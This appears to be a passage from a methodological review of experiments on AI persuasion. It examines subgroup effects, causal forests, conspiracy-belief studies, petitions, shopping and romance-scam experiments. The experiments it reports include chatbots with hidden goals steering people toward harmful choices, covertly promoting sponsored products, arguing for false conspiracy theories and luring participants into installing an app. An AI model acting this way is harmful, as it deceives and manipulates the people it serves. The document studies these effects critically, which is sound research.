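Most people in both groups gave the same answer as before, but a seven-point scale would produce this pattern even if the effect were not concentrated in a few people. If the AI shifted everyone's underlying opinion by 0.39 of a step, and people rounded to the nearest answer, about 39% would report a full step of movement and the other 61% would report none.

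Walter preregistered the question of whether the effect varied with initial opinion. People with stronger views in favour of Ukraine were more likely to moderate them, while those at the two extremes were about equally likely to move the full three steps to the middle. People with extreme views have the most room to look persuadable here, because someone at 7 can move three steps towards the middle and someone at 5 only one. This is the reverse of an ordinary ceiling effect, which limits how far people with extreme views can move.

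Walter also reports that older participants became slightly less moderate than younger ones, and that people with higher degrees became slightly more moderate. These results are weaker evidence of uneven persuasion than they appear, because the regression includes age and education but no interaction between them and the type of chatbot. Its coefficient for age describes how older people's answers changed in the treatment and control groups together. If older people became less moderate after either conversation, the coefficient could be the same even if the persuasive chatbot affected every age group equally. The same problem applies to the finding that liberals and conservatives did not differ.

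Walter's second experiment, with 838 people, was about immigration. It compared the AI with paid human persuaders and with a written list of arguments, and found no significant difference between the three. All the participants received some form of persuasion, so there was no untreated group against which to measure how much older or younger people's views changed.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

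All of these comparisons rank people by how much they changed a survey answer, and the ranking can change when researchers measure what people do. The two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used real petitions on subjects such as protecting trees and ending the use of facial recognition. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and accept updates from the organisation behind the petition. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, and by 19.7 in the second, with 9,950. It also raised average donations in the first experiment by 8 pence.

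In exploratory analyses, the researchers compared people who had supported the petition from the start with everyone else. In the first experiment, supporters were people who had rated their agreement above 5 out of 7. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who were not yet supporters, but it increased signing and other actions mainly among supporters. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions had started too near the top of the scale to move, and report that this does not explain the pattern.

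This makes sense if people sign when their willingness reaches a threshold. Suppose willingness in each group follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Supporters are on average 0.5 below the threshold, so 31% of them would sign without persuasion. Other people are on average 1.8 below it, so 4% of them would sign. If the AI adds 0.6 to everyone's willingness, 54% of supporters and 12% of the others sign. The same increase in willingness raises signing by 23 percentage points among supporters and 8 among the others, because more supporters were already close to the threshold.

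As on opinion scales, which group appears more susceptible also depends on the unit of measurement. In this example, the AI raises the signing rate by more percentage points among supporters, but it triples the rate among non-supporters and raises it by only three-quarters among supporters. The odds of signing also increase more for non-supporters, by a factor of 3.5 compared with 2.6 for supporters. Percentage points are the measure that matters for a campaign, or for anyone worried about how many extra people act.

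Lin and colleagues found signs of the same division in the American election. The chatbots changed candidate preference mostly among people who opposed their candidate, and raised the likelihood of voting mostly among people who already supported that candidate. In an exploratory analysis of how people said they would vote if the election were held that day, the two groups responded about equally. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two effects balanced out, with the AI winning over some opponents and motivating some lukewarm supporters to vote.

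The petition experiments also showed no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing (r = 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). Both correlations are across versions of the AI rather than across people, with 15 combinations of model and instruction type in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The instruction to provide facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Within any one version, the people who changed their minds most may still have been the ones who signed.

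Susceptibility therefore has to be defined in relation to a particular outcome. People who disagree with the AI will appear more susceptible in a study of opinions, while those who already half agree with it will appear more susceptible in a study of actions. The second group may matter more for some risks, because sympathetic people who have not yet acted need only a little persuasion to do so, and its effect will barely register on an opinion scale.

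### Differences these experiments could have missed

The table gives the smallest difference between a group and everyone else that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, for groups of three sizes. The figures come from applying the sample-size formula to the published standard errors where these are available for the right comparison, and otherwise to the assumptions below the table.

| Experiment | Average effect | Group is half the sample | Group is a tenth | Group is a hundredth |
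|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first two expert-persuader experiments | 13.9 points | 3.2 | 5.3 | 16 |
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, second experiment | 19.7 percentage points | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2.9 points | 2.5 | 4.1 | 12 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | 10.0 points | 7.2 | 12 | 36 |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 9.9 points | 9.3 | 16 | 47 |
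| Walter, Ukraine | 0.39 steps | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.9 |

The first row compares the AI with the control group. It assumes a standard deviation of 20 and a different person in each conversation. The second row uses signing rates of 21% and 40%, with a fifth of participants in the control group. The election rows concern the gap between two opposed chatbots, so the difference in a single chatbot's effect could be smaller or larger.

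The first two experiments are informative about large groups. If men had moved 5 points further than women in the expert-persuader experiments, a comparison with the control group would very probably have shown it. The Canadian and Polish experiments are much less sensitive. If the gap in Canada had been 20 points for a tenth of the sample and 9 points for everyone else, the experiment would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In Massachusetts, the difference between strong opponents and strong supporters would have had to be about 13 points for an 80% chance of detection.

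Using the strict Bonferroni correction for tests of 14 characteristics raises all of these thresholds by about a third. To detect a subgroup difference, the expert-persuader experiments would then need a gap of 7 points if the subgroup were 10% of the sample, or 21 points if it were 1%. If 1% of participants had moved 22 points while everyone else moved 14, the researchers would probably have missed the difference, even if one of their questions had identified those people perfectly.

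The levers study could do much better. If only 5,000 of its roughly 77,000 participants were in the control group, and answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, it could detect a difference of under 3 points for a subgroup making up a tenth of the sample and about 8 points for one making up a hundredth. That would be enough to test whether people with very little political knowledge, or unusually high trust in AI, change their views much more than everyone else.

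## Machine-learning searches for the most movable people

A planned comparison can find susceptible people only if a researcher thinks of the right characteristic beforehand. The people whose views change most might be those who trust AI but rarely use it, or older people with little interest in politics, and nobody would list every combination in advance. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, argue that studying only preregistered groups discards potentially valuable information, but trying out groups by hand soon produces false findings. A causal forest automates the search and uses separate data to find groups and to measure effects in them. Two teams have applied the method to AI persuasion, and both found larger effects among people who trusted AI more.

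### How a causal forest works

A forest consists of many decision trees, each of which divides participants into small groups. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, set out the original method. Suppose an experiment compares a persuasive chatbot with a control chat and asks everyone 20 background questions. To grow one tree, a computer

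1. draws a random subset of the participants and divides it into two halves;
2. takes the first half, tries out many characteristics and cut-offs, such as age over 50 or trust above 4 out of 7, and keeps the split that makes the estimated effects on its two sides differ most;
3. splits each of the resulting groups again in the same way, until the groups are small;
4. sorts the second half into the same groups and estimates the effect in each one from these people alone, by subtracting the control participants' mean rating from the persuaded participants' mean rating.

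Wager and Athey call a tree honest if it uses each participant's answer either to choose the groups or to estimate the effects in them, but not both. This prevents the exaggeration that arises when researchers use the same data to pick the group that looks most affected and to measure its effect.

A single tree depends heavily on which participants the computer drew, so the computer grows many trees from different subsets and averages their estimates. Because participants change roles from tree to tree, everyone's answers contribute to both tasks over many trees. The version most researchers now use adds two refinements. It first subtracts the rating that each person's characteristics would predict, so that high ratings are not mistaken for large movements (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2024, *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*). It then estimates each person's effect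 by comparing treated and control participants, weighting each by how often they land in the same group as that person.

A causal forest predicts an effect for every participant, but each prediction is still an average for people with the same questionnaire answers. Even a perfect forest therefore cannot identify unusually persuadable people if their answers don't distinguish them from other participants.

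### Testing whether the predicted differences are real

Predicted effects vary even when true effects do not, so a histogram of predicted effects is not evidence that people differ. An early version of Chernozhukov and colleagues' paper, *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017), reports a simulation in which the true effect is zero for everyone. When the researchers sorted people into groups by an ordinary random forest's predictions, the groups' average predictions were still far from zero.

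Chernozhukov and colleagues test the predictions on people whom the computer did not use to make them. One test fits the line

effect(x) = average effect + β × (predicted effect(x) − average prediction).

If β is 1, the predictions are the right size, and if it is zero, they contain no information about who moves further. A second test ranks the new people by predicted effect, divides them into groups such as quarters, and estimates the real effect in each group by comparing its treated and control members. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the method does not assume the ranking is right. The quarter predicted to move most can therefore turn out to have moved least. If the groups differ, the researcher compares the characteristics of the most and least affected. Because the results depend on how people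 are divided between the parts of the data, Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random splits of the data and report the median.

Sverdrup and colleagues give an example from outside persuasion. They studied 2,542 American soldiers in Afghanistan, using 410 characteristics recorded before deployment to predict how much heavy combat stress would raise each soldier's risk of post-traumatic stress disorder. The soldiers had not been randomly assigned to combat, so the researchers adjusted for these characteristics. They trained the forest on 60% of the soldiers and tested it on the rest. Heavy stress raised the risk by 6.3 percentage points on average. The effect was close to zero in the quarter with the lowest predictions and about 11 points above the average effect in the top fifth, with a standard error of about 5. For smaller top groups, the estimates were too imprecise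 to distinguish from the average, since even the top 1% of the test sample would have contained only about ten soldiers.

A forest can also pass its tests without finding real differences in how people respond. Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, analysed simulated data modelled on an experiment with 10,391 students in 76 American high schools. When they treated the students as unrelated individuals, the effects appeared to vary strongly. When they tested the same kind of forest on schools it had not been trained on, almost none of this variation remained, because the forest had learned the peculiarities of particular schools. Persuasion experiments have similar clusters, such as several conversations by one person or many conversations about one topic.

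Their analysis also shows that a broad search can miss variation that a planned comparison finds. With schools taken into account, β was 0.32 with a standard error of 0.31, so the forest had found no clear variation. But the organisers of the exercise had named two school characteristics in advance, and a simple comparison on one of them, students' existing beliefs about whether intelligence is fixed, found a clear difference in the effect (p = 0.003). Chernozhukov and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers should include characteristics they consider important in the analysis plan, because an open-ended search needs a larger sample to find them.

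### What importance scores and plots leave out

Rehill (2024) reviewed 133 published papers in *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?* and found that researchers usually present a forest's results through variable importance and graphs of predicted effects. The usual importance score counts how often the trees split on a characteristic, giving more weight to early splits. The score has no sign, so it does not show whether people with high trust move more or less than others. It also does not measure the size of the difference or test whether the difference could be due to chance.

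The trees have to split on something, so they produce a ranking of characteristics even when the AI changes everyone's views equally. Characteristics with many possible values tend to rank higher. Age, for example, offers dozens of cut-offs while gender offers only one or two, so age has more chances to produce a split that looks informative by chance. Related characteristics can also rank too low. If trust in AI and frequency of AI use both reflect enthusiasm for technology, some trees will split on one and some on the other, and each may look less important than the enthusiasm they share.

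Bénard and Josse (2023), in *Variable importance for causal forests*, propose a more meaningful score. It measures the share of the variation in predicted effects that disappears when a characteristic is left out of the model. But a characteristic closely related to the others still scores low, because the others provide much of the same information. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends interpreting such characteristics together.

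A partial-dependence plot shows how the predicted effect rises or falls as one characteristic varies and the others keep their values. It describes the model's predictions, which may be wrong for rare combinations of characteristics. The curve for age, for example, may depend on predictions for 80-year-olds who use AI as often as the typical participant, even if the experiment included almost none. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that a flat curve can hide opposite patterns. If trust makes young people easier to persuade and old people harder to persuade, the curve for trust may be flat because it averages the two groups.

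### The conspiracy experiments

The largest published search of this kind in AI persuasion comes from Costello and colleagues, who ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, and the participant rated it again. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. Participants who heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which another AI corrected the false claims.

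| Experiment and AI | Participants | Belief rose when the AI argued for | Belief fell when it argued against | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 25.7 |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 24.8 |
| 3: GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | about 320 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.3 |
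| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | about 320 | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41.4 |
| 4: Grok 4 | about 320 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39.4 |

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points as a result.

Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments and trained a causal forest to predict the gap in the last column for different kinds of people. They report strong evidence that the gap varied (p < 0.001). The gap was 17.5 points in the quarter of participants with the smallest estimated gap and 39.1 points in the quarter with the largest.

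Of the participants' characteristics, attitudes to AI best predicted the size of the gap. It was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of trust in AI and 4.2 points narrower for each standard deviation of how often people used it. Education narrowed the gap by 1.6 points, a barely significant result (p = 0.042). Age, race, religiosity, political identification and conservatism had no reliable link with it. The political results fit Coppock's view that people on different political sides respond to information in similar ways. The gap also varied with the theory under discussion. It was 38.7 points for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

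### What the most movable quarter means

The 39.1-point figure combines movement in two directions, like the gaps in the election experiments, so it does not mean that an AI moved these people 39 points. If the two movements were equal, each AI moved the top quarter by about 20 points and the bottom quarter by about 9. But they may not be equal. A group that rises 30 points and falls 9 has the same gap as one that rises 9 and falls 30, but only the first is especially easy to mislead.

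The gap does have one advantage over an ordinary pre–post change, because its maximum is the same wherever a person starts. Someone who starts at 70 can rise by 30 points or fall by 70, and someone who starts at 30 can rise by 70 or fall by 30, so the largest possible gap is 100 points for both. If the AI argued only one side, one of them would have more room to move than the other.

Differences between the AIs may explain part of the range across the quarters. Costello and colleagues gave the forest information about which experiment people were in and which AI they talked to. As the table shows, the average gap was about 40 points for Claude, Gemini and Grok, whose users made up about a quarter of all participants. The gap was lowest in the third experiment, which supplied a fifth of participants. The published figures imply that it was roughly 19 points there among conversations in which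 the AI did as instructed. If the researchers formed the quarters across the whole pool rather than within each experiment, differences between AIs could have produced most of the range from 17.5 to 39.1 even if everyone had been equally movable. These differences could also have contributed to the significant test result. This objection applies less to trust because the researchers measured it in standard deviations within each study.

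The pooled sample also excludes conversations in which the AI did not try to argue its assigned side, which happened much more often when it was told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2 complied with only 21% of those instructions. GPT-4o in the third experiment complied with 85% of them, compared with 99.5% of instructions to argue against a theory. Costello and colleagues judged compliance from the AI's first substantive reply, which responded to the participant's own description of the theory. If an AI refuses to promote the least plausible theories, the people left in that group will have described more plausible theories than the people in the comparison group. After these exclusions, random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike.

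The researchers had registered a causal forest as an exploratory analysis for the first two experiments, but they had not registered pooling the data from all four. The results are therefore a source of hypotheses to test on new participants, even where the p-values are very small.

A quarter of the sample is about 1,000 people, far from a rare and extreme group. A rough extrapolation gives an estimate for a smaller group identified by the same characteristics. If the true gaps for people with different characteristics followed a normal curve, and the bottom and top quarters averaged 17.5 and 39.1, the curve would have a mean of about 28 and a standard deviation of about 8.5. The top 1% would then average about 51 points, or about 25 in each direction, which is nearly twice the overall average. This figure would be lower if part of the range is due to differences between the AIs rather than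 between people.

A real tail would not follow such a curve, but the forest would probably not detect it. A tail of one per cent of the 3,996 participants would be 40 people. If each tree uses half the participants, and half of those to choose its splits, only about ten of the 40 would help determine them, five who heard each side.

### Large changes in the first experiment

Costello and colleagues examined the full distribution of belief changes in the first experiment. Belief fell by at least 40 points in 16% of participants when the AI argued against the theory, and rose by at least 40 points in 7% when it argued for it. This comparison was post hoc, but such a difference would very rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001), and the fourth experiment also found more large changes when the AI argued against the theory. Small changes were more common when the AI argued in favour. The researchers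 suggest that arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while arguing against it persuaded fewer people but led them to give it up more fully.

The scale explains part of the difference. The average starting belief was 55, so people had more room to fall than to rise. The published effect sizes imply that starting beliefs had a standard deviation of about 11. If those beliefs were roughly normally distributed, about nine in ten people could have fallen by 40 points, but only two-thirds could have risen by that much. Among people with enough room, about 18% would have fallen that far and about 10% would have risen that far, which is still a clear difference.

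These counts do not show that a distinct group of converts exists. If the groups were equal in size, the confidence intervals imply that changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 17 points when the AI argued for a theory and 24 when it argued against. With a standard deviation of 17 and the average rise of 13.6 points, a normal curve would put 6% of people above 40, almost the same as the 7% observed. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people had changes that large, slightly more than the 12% expected from a normal curve. Noise, real differences between people, or both could account for most of the spread in either case.

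One of the participants whose belief moved most in the second experiment was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the idea, and dropped to 10% after the correction. The second rating enters both changes, so a 99 entered carelessly would produce a large rise and then a large fall even in someone who isn't easy to move. On average, belief in the first experiment fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

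### What a control group would add

Costello and colleagues left out a control group because similar earlier experiments had found that chatting about an unrelated topic barely changed people's beliefs. This is reasonable for the overall averages, but it leaves three gaps for the most affected people.

A control group would show how many people change their answer by 40 points without any persuasion. An average change of zero can occur when half the group rises 15 points and the other half falls 15, so the earlier experiments' averages do not show how much of the 16% and the 7% is noise.

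A control group would also show how far the AI moved belief in each direction. Suppose belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, perhaps because describing a theory makes it seem more plausible. The true effects in the first experiment would then be a rise of 11.6 points and a fall of 14.1, instead of 13.6 and 12.1. The gap would still be 25.7, so the forest's main results would hold, but claims about one direction would be unreliable. For example, Costello and colleagues report that women moved 4.1 points further than men when the AI argued against a theory and no further when it argued in favour. Without a control group, that pattern could partly reflect women's belief drifting down after any conversation.

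Most importantly for the worry about manipulation, researchers could test whether trusting people are easier to mislead, rather than easier to move in general. This takes a larger sample, because an effect in one direction is about half the size of the gap between the two directions. If answers vary as much as in the first experiment, about 470 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that widens by 5.4 points per standard deviation of trust. Detecting an effect of 2.7 points against a control group would take about 1,900.

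### Trust and age in two elections

Lin and colleagues ran exploratory forests on their Canadian and Polish election experiments. As in the conspiracy experiments, the outcome was the gap between people who talked to one AI and people who talked to an opposing one. They trained each forest on part of the data, using 19 characteristics in Canada and 18 in Poland, and used the rest to estimate the effects they plotted for each characteristic. In Canada, trust in AI had the highest importance score, and effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. In Poland, age ranked highest, and effects were smaller among older people.

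The Canadian forest used only the 766 people whose chatbots could argue freely with facts, and it was trained on only some of them. Lin and colleagues plotted every characteristic with above-average importance. Some characteristics will exceed the average even in pure noise, so appearing in the plots is weak evidence that a characteristic matters. Each curve also holds the other characteristics at their medians, so it may not describe someone with both strong political views and no trust in AI. A direct test of the interaction between trust and the side the AI took would be easier to interpret. Judging by the published standard error, the Canadian experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.6 points per standard deviation of trust.

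Still, trust's first place in Canada is more credible because Costello and colleagues found the same pattern with different people, subjects and AIs. These AIs persuade largely by making many factual claims, which Costello and colleagues argue people cannot check mid-conversation. Someone who considers chatbots reliable will accept more of these claims, true or false, which plausibly explains why trusting people move further in either direction. The single question about trust is also a noisy measure, so the real association may be stronger. If half the variation in answers were noise, the 5.4 points would correspond to about 7.6.

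In the conspiracy experiments, trust also rose after the conversation, by 0.52 points on the seven-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. Trust measured at the end of a session, as in the DeepMind experiments, therefore partly reflects the conversation. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by using the answers people gave before the conversation.

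The researchers randomised which side the AI took, not how much people trusted it, so measuring trust beforehand does not show that it causes susceptibility. *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* (2023) illustrates this problem with an experiment that varies the age at which people leave school. Differences in benefit between occupations would still be correlations, since people choose occupations for reasons that may affect the benefit. People who trust chatbots may trust any confident source, hold their opinions less firmly, or be keener to give the answer the conversation seemed to call for. Costello and colleagues cite work in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought the AI was human. Trust in AI specifically is therefore not necessary for the average effect, though it could still strengthen it.

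To test whether trust makes people easier to persuade, researchers would have to vary it experimentally, for instance by showing a randomly chosen half of the participants examples of a chatbot's mistakes before the conversation. If trust does cause susceptibility, warnings that lower it should protect people. If it only accompanies another trait that makes people susceptible, it may help identify those at risk, but lowering it would do little for them.

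People who use AI a lot would be expected to trust it more, yet trust was associated with a wider gap and frequent use with a narrower one. If the published figures adjust trust and use for each other, someone a standard deviation above average in both would have a gap only 1.2 points wider than average, and the most movable people would be those who trust AI but haven't used it much. Regular users may have seen more of its mistakes, or may already have heard some of its arguments. If trust and use had a correlation of 0.5, trust alone would predict a gap only about 3.3 points wider (5.4 − 0.5 × 4.2), and use alone a gap about 1.5 points narrower (−4.2 + 0.5 × 5.4). A study that measured just one of them would therefore find a weaker link than a study that measured both.

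Age did not predict movement as consistently. It was the top-ranked predictor in Poland but had no reliable link with movement in the conspiracy experiments, although many of those participants were in their fifties and sixties. If Costello and colleagues estimated the link with age about as precisely as the one with education, a true difference of more than about 3 points per standard deviation of age is unlikely. Hackenburg and Margetts found the opposite of the Polish pattern, with tailored messages working better on people aged 46 or older.

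The Polish result may be a chance finding, which is more likely because age can be split at many cut-offs. It could also be real but specific to elections. Older voters may have firmer party loyalties, which would make them harder to sway on a choice between candidates. Costello and colleagues accepted only people who were unsure about their own theory, so an age difference caused by firmness of opinion would largely disappear in their sample. In that case, firmness would be the better characteristic to measure, and age would predict susceptibility only where older people's opinions are more settled.

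## Experiments on scams, purchases and bad advice

Buying the wrong product, trusting a fraudster or acting on a wrong answer can harm a person far more than moving a few points on an opinion scale, and vulnerable people have the most to lose. Most experiments on these decisions are smaller than the political ones, and few test who is affected most.

### Manipulative advice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One gave neutral help, one had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and one had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine. Others chose how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend or criticism at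 work. Each person completed three scenarios. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews, and people rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

When choosing products, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases after talking to the AI with a hidden goal, and in 28% after talking to the neutral one. The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%, so the average effect is either 33 or 27 percentage points. For personal problems, the rates were 42% and 13%. The list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful switches.

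The researchers also looked for traits that predicted bad choices. When choosing products, people with lower self-esteem made worse choices (p = 0.03). Unemployment (p = 0.08) and greater trust in AI (p = 0.09) were also associated with worse product choices, but not significantly. The paper does not highlight social support, the measure closest to isolation, as a predictor.

These results do not show who is easier to manipulate, because the regression, like Walter's, has no interaction between the traits and the type of AI. People with low self-esteem may make worse choices whichever AI they talk to. The regression also included at least 15 traits for each kind of decision, so chance alone would more likely than not produce at least one p-value as low as 0.03.

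The design also kept the experiment from studying the people of most concern. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, to avoid distressing them. Participants made choices for an imaginary user with a preset problem, so a lonely participant was never deciding what to do about their own loneliness.

### Real purchases and real rewards

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each picked a Kindle book to receive after the study. Software had secretly marked a fifth of the books, chosen at random, as sponsored.

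| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% |

The two unlabelled chatbots that did not try to hide their intent differed only in whether they tried to persuade, and persuasion added 34 percentage points. The labels made no significant difference.

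Participants could swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with persuasive chatbots and by 1.2 points in the search group. The difference suggests that perhaps one participant in 25 no longer wanted their book once they knew about the persuasion. These people come closest to having been steered against their own interest, although some may have been annoyed by the deception rather than unhappy with the book. Because sponsorship was random, sponsored books were on average no worse than the others.

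The paper's test for uneven effects compares the five AI models behind the chatbots, which did not differ significantly. Each condition had only about 400 participants. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between the two unlabelled chatbots would have to vary by at least 18 percentage points between two halves of the sample to be detected reliably, and by at least 30 points between a tenth of the sample and the rest.

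Only 22% of people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias, and 80% of these identified a product it had promoted. Failing to notice bias is not a moderator, so it doesn't identify the other 78% as a vulnerable group. People answered the question about bias after choosing, and someone the chatbot had completely persuaded had less reason to suspect it.

Rewards for correct answers can make people more careful. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but hardly anyone did when AI was available. They gave correct answers about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised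 wrong ones, people followed the AI less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Sabour and colleagues paid no reward for choosing the good option, so their participants may have been easier to steer than people spending their own money.

The near-disappearance of "I don't know" is also unusually informative about individuals. If 40% of people would decline to answer a question without AI and 2% decline with it, at least 38 of every 40 who would have declined must answer when they have AI, so the effect cannot come from a small susceptible minority.

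### Sceptics of genetically modified food

*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot built on the language model DeepSeek-V3. The control group got generic replies. The other three groups got replies personalized using their demographic details, their view of the risks, or both. Attitudes to the food and willingness to eat it improved in all four groups. Only replies personalized with both kinds of information produced a larger improvement than generic replies, mainly among people who already viewed the risks favourably.

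Among people worried about the risks, those who trusted science more or had more experience using AI were less affected. Costello and colleagues also found that frequent AI users changed their views less. People who knew more about AI, however, changed their attitudes more. The researchers had predicted that trust in science and general familiarity with AI would both make people more responsive. Sceptics who trust science may have already heard most of the chatbot's scientific case and kept their doubts for other reasons, such as past food scandals.

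These patterns are weak evidence about susceptibility. Everyone talked to the AI about the same subject, so the experiment can measure the benefit of personalisation but not the effect of the conversation itself. The improvement among worried people will include some regression to the mean. Three traits, two outcomes, three personalised chatbots and two groups of participants also allow 36 tests, enough for chance to produce one or two significant results. The sample was 94% college-educated and only 2% were over 55, so it provides little evidence about older or less educated people. A sceptic who was persuaded would also not necessarily be worse off, since Xi and colleagues regard the food as safe.

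### A week of messages from a scammer

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone by text for weeks before bringing up an investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) imitated the early stages of such a scam. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human operator and an AI, believing both were people. Both eventually asked the participant to install an app, according to *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026). The AI persuaded ten participants (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). Participants also trusted the AI more (p = 0.007) and sent it about 80% of their messages.

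Because every participant dealt with both the human and the AI, the researchers could see how each person responded to each partner, which is not possible in most experiments. The percentages alone don't show how many people complied with both. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six complied only with the AI and nobody only with the human, a difference with a p-value of 0.03. If nobody complied with both, then ten complied only with the AI and four only with the human, and the p-value is 0.18.

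The experiment compares an AI scammer with a human one, so it does not show how many people would have installed the app for a stranger who had not talked with them for a week first. It is also far too small to identify likely victims. With 11 people in each half of the sample, compliance with the AI would have to differ between the halves by about 60 percentage points to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

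### Recruiting a vulnerable group on purpose

If 5% of the participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were severely isolated, that was 12 people, or two for each combination of AI and type of decision. Researchers can get a large enough sample by deliberately recruiting severely isolated people, but what they can learn depends on the comparison group.

Suppose researchers test whether AI-written phishing emails are especially dangerous for older adults by sending one to a few hundred people over 70, and 15% click the harmful link. The result would show how often older people fall for that email, but not whether AI made any difference or whether younger people would click as often.

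Researchers could measure the effect of AI by sending half of the older people an ordinary phishing email instead. If 5% click on the ordinary email and 15% on the AI-written one, about 270 older participants are enough to detect the difference. To show that older people are more susceptible, researchers also need younger participants. If the AI-written email raises younger people's clicks from 5% to 10%, the effect is 5 percentage points larger for older people, and detecting this interaction takes about 3,900 people, half of them older. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, a general sample would need about 22,900 people to detect the same interaction.

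Deliberate recruitment is therefore much cheaper, but the way researchers find people can create false differences between groups. If they recruit older adults at community centres and younger adults on Prolific, the groups differ in survey experience and probably in how much they suspect a trick. Older people at a community centre also have more company than those who never leave home, so the sample would still miss the most isolated. Recruiting both age groups through the same channel would avoid the first problem but not the second.

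In Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues recruited a substantial sample in each of Britain, the United States and India so that they could compare countries. But they compared raw rates, which do not show where the AI had a larger effect.

A general sample is still better when researchers don't know which trait matters. Researchers who deliberately recruit older people can test a suspicion about that group, but they wouldn't learn that, say, self-esteem matters more than age unless they measured both.

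### Experts who followed the AI

If people who know little are the easiest to persuade, experts should be among the hardest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory service. All had experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what, and all worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

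The analysis required four choices with no single right answer, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each analyst and each choice, a secret coin flip determined which option the AI would favour, and the AI made the best honest case for it. Analysts chose the AI's option 86% of the time. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, but only 15% mentioned the AI. They were not necessarily hiding its role, because the questions asked for reasons, and an argument can be a good reason whoever thought of it.

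*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) compared analysts whose AI favoured one option with analysts whose AI favoured the other. The gap in their choices was 72 percentage points. As in the election experiments, this gap combines two pushes in opposite directions, so if the pushes were equal, each AI moved choices by about 36 points from where they would have been. For the final recommendation, which had its own coin flip, the gap was 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four methodological choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

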